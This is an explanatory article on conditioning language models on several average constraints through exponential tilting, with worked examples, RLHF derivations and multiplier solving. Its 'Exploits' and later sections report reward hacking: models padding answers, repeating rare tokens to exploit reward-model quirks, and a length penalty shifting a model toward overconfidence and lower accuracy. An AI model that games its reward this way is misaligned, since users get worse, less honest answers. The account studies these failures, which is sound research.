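# Conditioning a language model on several reward constraints at once: exponential tilting with several multipliers

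## What does it mean to condition a model on several average scores?

Conditioning a language model on average scores means changing its probabilities as little as possible while making chosen quantities, such as helpfulness, harmfulness or length, reach set averages over its outputs. The idea underlies much of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that train language models on human judgements of their answers and helped turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT.

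### Outputs as a probability distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a fixed prompt, the model therefore defines a distribution over whole outputs, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) analyses it as one. The *reference policy*, written p, is this distribution before anyone applies a reward. It most often comes from a model that has already learned to follow instructions, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026).

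A *statistic* is any number computed from an output, such as its length in tokens, its score from a classifier, or its log-probability under p. An *average constraint* requires the mean of a statistic over the model's outputs to reach a target or stay under one. Many distributions usually satisfy the same constraint, so choosing among them requires a measure of how far each is from p.

The standard measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a new distribution q it is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of the log of the ratio between new and old probability:

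KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose the reference policy answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and training moves it to 90% "yes". The divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the divergence is not strictly a distance. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it is infinite if q gives any probability to an output that p never produces.

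### Reward models and the RLHF objective

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so RLHF learns a score from human comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a *reward model*, usually a modified language model, is trained to give each answer y a single number r(y) that predicts their choices. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the predicted chance that a person picks answer 1 over answer 2 is 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). This chance depends only on the difference between the scores, and a lead of one point makes it 73%. The reward model is an approximation of human preference, fitted to a finite set of comparisons.

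Maximising this score alone has a bad optimum. If one output has the highest reward, the best policy produces that output every time. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse does not depend on flaws in the reward: even a perfect score would lead to a model with one thing to say. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and maximises

average reward under q − β · KL(q‖p)

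where β sets the price of each nat of movement. As of 2026 most implementations use some penalty of this kind, Lambert reports.

This objective has an exact solution. Take p, multiply the probability of each output by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by whatever number makes the total equal one:

t(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The number Z, the sum of the multiplied weights, is the *normaliser*. Substituting the definition of t into KL(q‖t) and rearranging shows that the objective equals β · log Z − β · KL(q‖t). The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when q = t, so t is optimal.

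A distribution of this form is an *exponential tilt* of p, and the weight on the statistic, here 1/β, is its *multiplier*. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the distribution unchanged, because the constant cancels when we divide by Z. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as a Bayesian update, with p as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence, which is one reason to speak of "conditioning" a model on a reward.

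### Filtering, batch conditioning and penalised training

People use similar words for three operations that treat individual outputs quite differently.

*Filtering* sets a score threshold for each output. We draw an output from p, and if its score is too low, we discard it and draw again. Outputs that fail end up with probability zero, and the rest keep their relative probabilities, so one that was twice as likely as another remains twice as likely.

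*Batch conditioning* draws a large batch of outputs from p, computes the batch's average scores, and keeps the whole batch if those averages pass the test. A poor output can be kept if the others in its batch make up for it. By a theorem called the Gibbs conditioning principle, a random member of a large batch that passes approximately follows the distribution that meets the required averages with the smallest KL divergence from p. Batch conditioning is useful for explaining what an average constraint means, but it is impractical for sampling because passing batches become exponentially rare as the batch grows.

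*Penalised training* adjusts the model's parameters to maximise reward minus β times KL divergence. The developer chooses β, which determines the average reward, whereas with an average constraint the developer chooses the average reward, and that determines the multiplier. The two problems have the same solution when 1/β equals that multiplier, though actual training only approximates it.

To see how the filter and the average constraint differ, suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a vague one with reward 0, a plain one with reward 1 and a long one with reward 2. The filter discards any answer with a reward below 1. The average constraint requires a mean reward of 1.5, the same mean that the filter produces.

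| | Reward | Reference policy | After filtering | After the average constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague answer | 0 | 50% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Plain answer | 1 | 25% | 50% | 21.4% |
| Long answer | 2 | 25% | 50% | 64.3% |
| Mean reward | | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| KL divergence from p (nats) | | 0 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

The filter removes the vague answer and leaves the other two at even odds. The average constraint keeps all three and triples an answer's relative odds for each extra point of reward (the multiplier is log 3, about 1.1, so β is about 0.91). It reaches the same mean with a little over half the divergence. Even batches of only four answers drawn from p come close to this result. About 7% of these batches have a mean reward of at least 1.5, and a random answer from one of those is vague 10.5% of the time, plain 21.1% and long 68.4%.

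*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) puts both kinds of requirement into one framework. Its example asks that every output be about sports, a "pointwise" constraint, and that half of the outputs mention a female character, a "distributional" one. No single text can satisfy or violate the distributional constraint. The pointwise constraint can be treated as an extreme case of an average, in which each text scores 1 if it is about sports and 0 otherwise, and the average must be exactly 1. The multiplier then goes to infinity, and the tilt becomes a filter that keeps only texts about sports.

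In *The Reweighting Principle in Statistical Mechanics*, Romano (2026) draws the same contrast between hard constraints, which remove part of a distribution, and soft constraints, which reweight the distribution to fix an average. Romano argues that the two agree on large-scale quantities as a system grows. This is also why batch conditioning can impose a hard constraint on the whole batch while only gently tilting the distribution of each output in it.

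### Exploits

Whether tilting a model towards high reward improves its answers depends on the reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the "proxy gap" as an output's true value minus its measured reward. An *exploit* is a kind of output for which this gap is negative, meaning that its measured reward is higher than its true value.

Padding is the familiar case, which Wang and colleagues trace to the raters' comparisons. Raters find complex answers hard to judge and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. The reward model learns this pattern, and training then lengthens answers because extra words are an easy way to raise the score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about the health benefits of regular exercise. A ten-word answer lists better cardiovascular health, stronger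 muscles and less stress. The padded version takes 41 words to list the same three benefits, with phrases like "muscular fortification through resistance training".

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one surface feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness). The wordier answer won 60.1% of the time. Because a longer answer can be better, the researchers also collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority view. Across the five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations.

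Some reward models now penalise long answers instead of favouring them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing an incorrect solution with a correct one that was either concise or drawn out. An older model favoured the drawn-out solutions. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, penalised them so much that they sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long right one. Short answers can exploit those models, so the exploit depends on the reward model and can change when someone repairs it.

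To see how a tilt treats an exploit, suppose the long answer in the three-answer example is the plain one with padding, so it deserves 1 point but gets 2. The average constraint raises measured reward from 0.75 to 1.5, but true quality only from 0.5 to 0.86. About half of the gain is undeserved, and the padded answer becomes three times as likely as the equally good plain one. In general, overrating an output by d points multiplies its odds against an equally good, correctly rated one by exp(d/β). At β = 0.5, one undeserved point multiplies the odds by 7.4. The filter does better in this example because both answers clear the bar and their relative odds stay the same, but a bar at 2 would leave only the padded one.

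### Why add more constraints?

The KL penalty limits exploits to some extent, but it penalizes every departure from the reference policy, including improvements. A natural response is to measure the specific failure and constrain it.

Limiting harm is the best-established case. A single score for "good answer" combines helpfulness and harmlessness inside the reward model, where nobody can see or set the trade-off between them. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF as learning a helpfulness reward and a harm cost from separate comparisons, then maximising average reward minus β times KL divergence while keeping average cost at or below a chosen limit. The average is over prompts as well as outputs, so a few high-cost answers can be allowed if the rest have low enough costs.

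A length constraint limits padding directly by capping the average number of tokens. A likelihood constraint, which sets a floor on the average log-probability under p, discourages outputs that hardly resemble ordinary text. Lambert describes policies that learned to repeat rare tokens because quirks of the reward model gave such strings high scores. The reference policy would almost never write these strings, so the floor limits how often the new policy can produce them.

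The usual method for handling several constraints at once, described in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), is to give each constrained score a multiplier of zero or more, add the weighted scores to the reward, and subtract β times KL divergence as before. Once the multipliers are fixed, this is ordinary RLHF with a composite reward, and its solution multiplies p(y) by one exponential factor for each score.

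The composite reward still includes only what somebody chose to measure. A cap on length reduces the reward for padding, but not for a short answer that the reward model overrates for some other reason. An exploit may even be *invisible*, meaning that it scores no worse than honest outputs on every constrained statistic. When probability leaves the padded answers, the tilt gives more of it to outputs that still score well, so it is unclear whether added constraints remove exploits or move probability from one exploit to another.

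There is already evidence that constraining one property of a model's answers can change others. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a modern reward model with a length penalty at three strengths, one of them zero. A penalty of fixed strength acts like an average-length constraint whose multiplier the experimenter sets by hand. As the penalty rose, the mean answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions from TriviaQA fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Runs without the penalty showed neither change, which suggests that the penalty caused them, not RLHF.

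Hedging may explain the shift. Phrases that express doubt take up tokens, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already score them lower. Fein and colleagues found that adding a hedge to the correct answer cut the accuracy of their five reward models by 22.6% on average. Results from one small model and one reward model cannot establish how common such shifts are. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases of this kind and found none that reported enough to tell whether a bias had been removed or had shifted to another feature. Twelve of them measured quality on the trained model's own outputs and found an improvement, but did not report the accompanying changes in features such as confidence and flattery that would show where the probability had gone.

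## Why does each constraint add one exponential factor?

A counting argument shows that a draw from a large batch with the required averages follows the distribution closest to p in KL divergence. Minimising the KL divergence under those constraints gives p multiplied by one exponential factor per constraint.

### How rare is an unusual batch?

Draw n outputs independently from p and note what fraction of the batch each output makes up. These fractions are the batch's *composition*. In a large batch the composition is usually close to p, and *Sanov's theorem* gives the chance of any other composition q:

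chance that n draws look like q ≈ exp(−n · KL(q‖p))

The two sides have the same exponential rate, meaning that minus the log of the chance, divided by n, tends to KL(q‖p) as n grows. For a set of compositions, the member closest to p determines the rate, under regularity conditions set out in *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning* (Csiszar, Cover and Choi, 1987).

The formula comes from counting sequences. A sequence of n draws with composition q has log-probability n · Σ q(y) log p(y). The number of such sequences is n! divided by the product of the factorials of the counts, and for large n its log is about −n · Σ q(y) log q(y). Adding the two logs gives the log-probability of drawing composition q in any order, which is about −n · KL(q‖p).

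If the reference policy answers "yes" half the time, a composition with 90% "yes" lies 0.37 nats from it. In ten draws, the chance of at least nine yeses is 1.1%, a rate of 0.45 nats per draw. In 100 draws, the chance of at least 90 is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, a rate of 0.39 nats per draw.

For average constraints, exp(−n · KL) is also an upper bound on P, the chance that a batch passes, at every batch size n. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (Yu, 2022) gives a short proof. Conditioning on passing gives the whole batch a new distribution, whose KL divergence from the original is exactly −log P nats. (The filter in the three-answer example kept half of the outputs, so the divergence was log 2, or 0.69 nats.) This divergence is at least n times the divergence from p of a randomly chosen member of the conditioned batch. Every passing batch has the required averages, so the random member's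 distribution has them too, and its divergence from p is at least the smallest that the constraints allow. Therefore P is at most exp(−n · KL), where KL is that smallest divergence.

### From a batch to a single draw

In the earlier three-answer example, vague, plain and long answers earn 0, 1 and 2 points, and the target mean is 1.5. Only four compositions of a batch of 14 have exactly that mean.

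| Vague | Plain | Long | KL divergence from p (nats) | Share of passing batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 0.69 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 0.46 | 23.8% |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 0.40 | 52.8% |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 0.48 | 21.1% |

Among passing batches of 14, the most common composition is two vague, three plain and nine long answers, which matches the tilt's proportions exactly (14.3%, 21.4% and 64.3%). It occurs 23 times as often as the composition with no vague answers, which has the filter's proportions. In batches of 140, the composition with the tilt's proportions is about 10¹⁷ times as common as the one with the filter's. A random answer from a passing batch of 14 is vague 13.8% of the time, plain 22.5% and long 63.8%, already close to the tilt's proportions.

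*The concentration game* (2026) sketches the general argument. Let q* be the distribution closest to p among those that meet the constraints. If another distribution meets them and lies δ nats from q*, its divergence from p is at least KL(q*‖p) + δ. By Sanov's theorem, batches with that composition are about exp(−nδ) times as likely as batches near q*, so nearly all passing batches have compositions near q*. The draws in a batch are interchangeable, so each follows the average composition. This is the Gibbs conditioning principle. The argument also gives a reason to measure closeness by KL divergence, since that measure arises from counting batches.

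Csiszar proved a general version in *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984). The theorem has four main conditions:

- The draws are independent and come from the same p.
- The set of allowed distributions is convex, meaning that any mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed. Every list of average constraints has this property.
- At least one allowed distribution has a finite divergence from p.
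- The chance of passing falls at the rate in Sanov's theorem. With finitely many outputs and a floor on each average, it is enough that some distribution clears every floor with room to spare.

Under these conditions, the KL divergence between the distribution of a single draw and q* tends to zero as the batch grows. The draws also behave almost like independent draws from q*, even though the test applied to the batch as a whole.

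When a constraint fixes an average exactly, a batch with real-valued scores almost never meets it. Cattiaux and Gozlan (2002), in *Deviations Lower Bounds and Conditional Principles*, therefore allow a margin around each target and show that the margin can shrink to zero as the batch grows, as long as it does not shrink too fast. They also assume that no statistic is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. If a developer breaks this assumption by constraining both length in tokens and a penalty proportional to length, the tilt is still unique, but many pairs of multipliers produce it.

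The statistics must be bounded, or their extreme values must be rare enough for the normaliser to stay finite. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, showed that a closest distribution exists for bounded statistics if any allowed distribution has finite divergence from p. For unbounded statistics, he required the set of multipliers with a finite normaliser to be open and the targets to lie strictly inside the attainable range. Léonard and Najim, in *An extension of Sanov's theorem*, extended the conditioning principle to statistics with only some finite exponential moments. A language model with a maximum output length has finitely many outputs, so any statistic that is finite on each of them is bounded. The result can still fail for unbounded statistics in idealised models, and very large values cause problems at realistic batch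 sizes.

### Solving for the closest distribution

Let f₁, …, f_k be the statistics and a₁, …, a_k their targets. The problem is to minimise

Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

subject to Σ q(y) f_i(y) = a_i for each i, and Σ q(y) = 1. Lagrange's method gives each condition a multiplier: λ_i for the i-th average and ν for the total probability. It then looks for a point where the following expression is flat in every q(y):

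Σ q(y) log( q(y)/p(y) ) − Σ λ_i ( Σ q(y) f_i(y) − a_i ) − ν ( Σ q(y) − 1 )

Setting the derivative with respect to a single q(y) to zero gives

log( q(y)/p(y) ) + 1 − λ₁f₁(y) − … − λ_k f_k(y) − ν = 0

and solving for q(y) gives

q(y) = p(y) · exp( λ₁f₁(y) + … + λ_k f_k(y) ) · exp(ν − 1)

The probabilities must add to one, so exp(ν − 1) equals 1/Z, where Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(λ₁f₁(y) + … + λ_k f_k(y)) over all outputs. The result is the exponential tilt:

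q*(y) = p(y) · exp(λ₁f₁(y)) · … · exp(λ_k f_k(y)) / Z

Each average is linear in q, so its derivative adds one term, λ_i f_i(y), to the log of q(y)/p(y). Exponentiating turns the sum of these terms into a product, with one factor exp(λ_i f_i(y)) for each constraint. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) follows the same steps for a single reward and notes that the solution is unique because KL divergence is strictly convex.

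Csiszar derived the exponential form in 1975 without Lagrange multipliers. He considered small shifts of probability between outputs that leave the total and every constrained average unchanged. If q* is the distribution closest to p that meets the constraints, no such shift can bring it closer, so the average of log(q*/p) must also stay the same. This means log(q*/p) is a constant plus a weighted sum of the f_i, since only quantities of that form keep the same average under every such shift. Two outputs with the same value on every constrained statistic therefore keep the relative odds they had under p.

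A zero derivative identifies a candidate, and the *Pythagorean relation* confirms that it is the minimum. For any other distribution r with the same averages,

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q*) + KL(q*‖p)

The log ratio log(q*/p) equals λ₁f₁ + … + λ_k f_k − log Z. The statistics have the same averages under r as under q*, so the average of log(q*/p) is also the same under both, and it equals KL(q*‖p). Splitting log(r/p) into log(r/q*) + log(q*/p) and averaging over r therefore gives KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q*) + KL(q*‖p). Since KL(r‖q*) is positive unless r equals q*, every rival is further from p than q* is. In the three-answer example, the filter has the same mean reward as the tilt, and its divergence from p splits as 0.693 = 0.298 + 0.395.

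The relation has the form of Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergence in place of squared length. Csiszar therefore treats q*, known as the *information projection*, as a projection of p onto the set of allowed distributions. For a general convex set, the relation holds with ≥ in place of =.

The derivation assumes that some distribution satisfying the constraints gives positive probability to every output that p can produce. This fails if every text must be about sports, because texts on other subjects must then have probability 0. Khalifa and colleagues handle such cases by adding a factor that is 0 for outputs that no allowed distribution can contain and 1 for all others.

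### Floors, caps and slack constraints

With an equality constraint, the multiplier can be positive or negative. In the three-answer example, the target of 1.5 gave a multiplier of log 3. A target of exactly 0.5 gives log(2/3), about −0.41, which makes vague answers more common.

An inequality constraint restricts the sign of its multiplier. A floor, such as "mean reward at least 1.5", has a multiplier of zero or more, because the closest distribution never lowers a statistic to satisfy a floor. A cap has a multiplier of zero or less, though many papers write caps with a minus sign in the exponent and keep the multiplier non-negative. *Gibbs principle with infinitely many constraints* (Chaintron, Conforti and Reygner, 2024) uses this convention and extends the formula to infinitely many constraints by replacing the sum with an integral.

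If the best solution without an inequality already satisfies it, the constraint is slack and its multiplier is zero. For example, a floor of 0.5 on mean reward changes nothing, because p already averages 0.75. An inequality with a non-zero multiplier is binding, and the solution meets it exactly, because satisfying it by a wider margin would increase the divergence. Batch conditioning has the same property because, among batches that clear a floor above p's average, those well above the floor are exponentially rarer than those just above it.

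With several constraints, we cannot tell from the reference policy p alone which ones bind. Suppose p's answers to a prompt are 40% unhelpful and short, 10% unhelpful and long, 20% helpful and short, and 30% helpful and long. The developer wants at least 80% to be helpful and at most 40% to be long. Exactly 40% of p's answers are long, so the length cap alone would require no tilt. But helpful answers are more often long, so tilting only on helpfulness to reach 80% raises the share of long answers to 52%. Both constraints therefore bind when imposed together, with a multiplier of 1.59 on helpfulness and −0.53 on length.

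### Why adding a constraint changes the earlier multipliers

In the example, solving each constraint once and multiplying the results together fails because each new factor changes the average that the previous one had set. The table shows what happens when we alternate between the two targets (80% helpful, 40% long), each time moving to the closest distribution that meets the current one.

| Step | Helpful | Long |
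|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 40% |
| Impose helpfulness | 80% | 52% |
| Impose length | 76.9% | 40% |
| Impose helpfulness again | 80% | 41.1% |
| Impose length again | 79.8% | 40% |
| Limit | 80% | 40% |

The first tilt used a helpfulness multiplier of log 4, about 1.39. In the final solution it rises to 1.59, because the length factor reduces the share of helpful answers. Csiszar proved that on a finite set this cycle always converges to the closest distribution that meets all the constraints, provided the constraints are equalities and p allows some distribution that meets them. A single pass generally satisfies only the last constraint, unless each factor leaves the other averages unchanged, as it would if helpfulness and length were independent under p.

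An existing tilt can still be a useful starting point. Csiszar showed that if we project p onto the first equality constraint, then project the result onto the distributions that meet both constraints, we get the same answer as projecting p onto both directly. Khalifa and colleagues confirm that developers can add constraints to their method incrementally.

This shortcut can fail when the constraints are inequalities. Suppose a floor on helpfulness was binding, and a later floor on accuracy is so high that meeting it alone also guarantees the required helpfulness. Solving from p now gives a helpfulness multiplier of zero, but solving from the old tilt keeps it at or above its old value, because a floor can only add to the existing weight. The result is then further from p than necessary, so the safe procedure is to return to p and solve for all the multipliers again.

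### Why RLHF gives the same family

With the right β, penalised training reaches the same distribution as an average constraint. For several constraints, this follows from an extended form of the identity that solved the RLHF objective, which holds for every distribution q:

λ₁ · (average of f₁ under q) + … + λ_k · (average of f_k under q) − KL(q‖p) = log Z − KL(q‖q*)

The right-hand side is largest when q equals q*. The distribution that meets the targets with the smallest divergence therefore also maximises a weighted sum of the statistics minus the divergence, with the multipliers as weights. If f₁ is the reward and its multiplier is positive, dividing this objective by λ₁ gives the RLHF objective with β = 1/λ₁ and a weight of λ_i/λ₁ on each other statistic. In the four-answer example, the objective is the share of helpful answers, minus 0.34 times the share of long ones, minus 0.63 times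 the KL divergence.

In the three-answer example, lowering β from infinity towards zero raises the mean reward from 0.75 towards 2, and each target in between corresponds to one β. Csiszar's 1975 paper also explains that the multiplier, 1/β, is the slope of the smallest possible divergence as the target moves, so raising the target from 1.5 to 1.51 adds about 0.011 nats. RLHF stops where one more nat of divergence would raise the mean reward by only β points.

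The symbols vary between papers. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, λ is the weight on harm cost in a net reward, which the tilt divides by β. So the multiplier on cost, as used here, is −λ/β, and setting λ to zero gives the ordinary reward tilt. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses β for the multiplier, so a large β there means a weak penalty.

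The equivalence assumes the policy can be any distribution. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) derives a unique optimal policy in such a setting. A real network can represent only some distributions, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* points out that the objective is no longer concave in the network's parameters, so training can settle on a distribution other than the tilted one.

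The exponential factors also apply to whole outputs, even though the model writes one token at a time. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* works out a simple case in which each token depends only on the previous one and the reward is a sum over steps. The tilt then splits into one factor per step, but the correct probability of the next token also depends on the total tilted weight of everything that could follow it, which a recursion computes backwards from the end of the output. Tilting each token by its own reward and renormalising at each step therefore generally gives a different distribution from tilting whole outputs.

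### What changes when there are many prompts?

So far the prompt has been fixed. In training, prompts come from a distribution D(x), and the constraints usually apply to averages over prompts and outputs together. There are two ways to extend the tilt to this case, and they give different models.

One way to apply the constraints is to treat each prompt–output pair as a single draw and condition on the average rewards. This tilts the distribution over pairs, with one normaliser Z. The share of prompt x changes from D(x) to D(x) · Z(x)/Z, where Z(x) is the total tilted weight of that prompt's outputs. Prompts on which the model easily gets high reward therefore become more common.

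RLHF cannot do this, because users choose the prompts. It keeps D fixed and minimises the KL divergence averaged over prompts. The average constraint appears once in the problem, so it has one multiplier. The condition that probabilities add to one appears once per prompt, so each prompt gets its own normaliser:

q(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp( λ₁f₁(x, y) + … + λ_k f_k(x, y) ) / Z(x)

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same structure, with the states of a decision process in place of prompts. It has one multiplier for a constraint averaged over states and a separate normalising multiplier for each state.

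Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard. The reference policy gives a good answer to 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, and the developer wants 80% of answers to be good.

| | Good answers, easy prompts | Good answers, hard prompts | Share of hard prompts | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| Conditioning on pairs | 94.1% | 50% | 32% | 0.19 |
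| Fixed prompts, average of 80% | 96.5% | 63.5% | 50% | 0.28 |
| Fixed prompts, at least 80% on each | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0.42 |

Conditioning on pairs reaches the target partly by dropping hard prompts. On the original mix, the same model would give only 72% good answers. If the mix is held fixed, the odds of a good answer must rise about 7-fold on every prompt, compared with 4-fold for pairs. A constraint on the average still lets success on easy prompts make up for failure on hard ones. Preventing this requires a separate constraint for each prompt, with its own multiplier. Here the easy prompts already meet their constraint, and the odds on hard prompts must rise 16-fold.

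The fixed mix also has a batch version, in which we choose the prompts in advance, draw one answer to each, and keep the batch if its average score passes. The draws are independent but no longer identically distributed, so Csiszar's theorem does not apply directly. If there are finitely many distinct prompts and each appears many times, the counting argument works within each prompt and gives the same formula.

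*Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (Cator and Ferrari, 2026) covers the case where each draw has one score, a non-negative whole number, and the distribution may differ between draws. When a long sequence of these scores is conditioned on a high total, the scores in any fixed group become independent in the limit. Each then follows its own original distribution tilted by the same multiplier, with its own normaliser.

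Their theorem requires each score's distribution to be log-concave, which means roughly that it has a single peak and no gaps. Good-or-bad scores always meet this requirement, but scores that are usually 0 or 5 and rarely anything between do not. The theorem also requires a technical condition closely related to the total variance growing without limit. Cator and Ferrari show what can happen when this condition fails, using normally distributed scores whose variances have a finite sum. Conditioning on the total then narrows the spread of the first score, whereas a tilt would only shift its mean.

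## How are the multipliers set, and how does one constraint affect another?

Each factor shifts the other averages, so we have to solve for all the multipliers together. This is a convex problem with one unknown per constraint. Its derivatives show how the solution changes when a target moves.

### The log-normaliser and its derivatives

The *log-normaliser* is the log of Z, treated as a function of the multipliers:

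A(λ) = log Σ p(y) · exp( λ₁f₁(y) + … + λ_k f_k(y) )

Let q be the tilt with multipliers λ, and let m_i be the mean of f_i under q. Differentiating A with respect to λ_i puts a factor f_i(y) inside the sum and divides by Z, which gives the tilted mean:

∂A/∂λ_i = Σ q(y) f_i(y) = m_i

For the second derivative, we need to know how a multiplier changes the probabilities. Raising λ_j changes q(y) at the rate q(y) · (f_j(y) − m_j), so outputs with an above-average f_j gain probability and the others lose it. The mean of f_i therefore changes at the rate

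∂m_i/∂λ_j = Σ q(y) f_i(y) (f_j(y) − m_j) = Cov(f_i, f_j)

The *covariance* Cov(f_i, f_j) of two statistics is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to be high together. The covariance of a statistic with itself is its variance. We write C for the matrix of these covariances.

The targets a₁, …, a_k are met when m_i = a_i for every i, which is where the *dual function* is flat:

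D(λ) = A(λ) − λ₁a₁ − … − λ_k a_k

The variance of a weighted sum of statistics is never negative, so D is convex and any point where its gradient is zero minimizes it. We search over k multipliers instead of the probabilities of all possible texts.

The smallest KL divergence that the targets allow equals −D at the multipliers that minimize D. At any other multipliers, −D is a lower bound on that divergence. In the three-answer example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and a target mean of 1.5, guessing λ = 1 gives a lower bound of 0.392 nats, while the correct multiplier, log 3, gives the exact minimum of 0.395 nats.

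Newton's method finds the multipliers quickly in small problems. In the four-answer example, 50% of answers under the reference policy p are helpful and 40% are long. Helpfulness has variance 0.25, length has variance 0.24, and their covariance is 0.1. The targets are 80% helpful and 40% long. The first step gives multipliers of 1.44 for helpfulness and −0.60 for length, which make 77.2% of answers helpful and 37.6% long. Recomputing the covariances and taking a second step gives 1.58 and −0.53, which make 79.9% helpful and 40.0% long. The exact multipliers are 1.59 and −0.53.

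For a floor, the search covers only multipliers of zero or more. If D has its minimum at zero and slopes upwards there, the mean is above the floor and the constraint is slack. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that one earlier training method didn't restrict multipliers to zero or more, so it may not solve the original problem.

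Huang and colleagues also derive the dual function for many prompts, which averages the log normalisers over prompts. Its second derivative depends on the average covariance within prompts, so differences between prompts don't affect it. In the earlier example, 80% of answers to easy prompts and 20% of answers to hard ones were good. The variance within prompts is 0.16, but the variance over all prompt–output pairs is 0.25. Raising the multiplier by 0.1 therefore adds about 1.6 percentage points of good answers when the mix of prompts is fixed, compared with about 2.5 when conditioning on prompt–output pairs.

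### Redundant constraints and impossible targets

If every weighted sum of the statistics varies between outputs, D curves upwards in every direction and has at most one minimum. With many prompts the condition is stricter. Huang and colleagues show that the multipliers are unique only if no weighted sum depends on the prompt alone. For example, constraints on the length of the answer and on the combined length of prompt and answer are redundant, because the prompt fixes the difference between the two lengths.

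The targets of redundant constraints must agree exactly, because D has no minimum if they conflict even slightly. Avellaneda (1998), in *The Minimum-Entropy Algorithm and Related Methods for Calibrating Asset-Pricing Models*, solves the same mathematical problem in finance, where the outputs are states of the economy, the statistics are the payoffs of securities, and the targets are the securities' market prices. Avellaneda advises against including redundant securities because they make the solution unstable.

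Targets can also be impossible to meet. In the three-answer example, no distribution has a mean reward of 2.1, so D falls without limit as the multiplier grows. A mean of exactly 2 is possible only if every answer is the long one. The multiplier then goes to infinity, as it does when every text must be about sports, and the divergence approaches log 4, or 1.39 nats.

Targets can be possible separately but not together. If every helpful answer that p can produce is long, a developer could make 80% of answers helpful or limit long answers to 40%, but not both. A weighted sum of the statistics shows the conflict. If each answer gets 1 point for being helpful and loses 1 point for being long, no answer scores above zero, but the two targets together require an average of at least 0.4.

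*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* gives a test for whether a single floor on a learned score is attainable, allowing for errors in the score. The test uses the policy that always picks the answer with the highest estimated score. If that policy's mean estimated score exceeds the floor by more than the possible estimation error, then a true mean score strictly above the floor is attainable.

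According to the same paper, a target such as "mean safety of at least 1" may have no fixed meaning. Human comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the scores would fit them equally well if 5 were added to every score for one prompt, but the mean would rise. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting targets as improvements over the reference policy, so any such shift cancels.

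### What happens when a target moves?

The means respond to the multipliers at rates given by C, so the inverse matrix gives the change in multipliers that a small change in targets requires:

change in λ = C⁻¹ · (change in a)

Changing one target generally changes the multipliers on all the statistics, unless the statistics are uncorrelated. The formula applies only to binding constraints. A slack constraint's multiplier stays at zero until the change is large enough to make the constraint bind.

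With a single target, the multiplier is the rate at which the smallest possible divergence changes as the target changes. Chaintron and colleagues prove a similar result for several inequality constraints: if we loosen them all by the same small amount, the smallest possible divergence falls at a rate equal to the total size of the multipliers. In the four-answer example, lowering the helpfulness floor to 79% and raising the length cap to 41% reduces the divergence of 0.22 nats by about 0.02.

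### Two correlated scores

The interaction is easiest to see with normally distributed scores. Suppose that reward and safety each have mean 0 and variance 1 under p, with a correlation of −0.5, so answers with higher reward tend to be less safe. For normal scores, a tilt shifts the means and leaves the covariances unchanged, so the formula above is exact for changes of any size. The means are

reward: λ₁ − 0.5λ₂
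safety: λ₂ − 0.5λ₁

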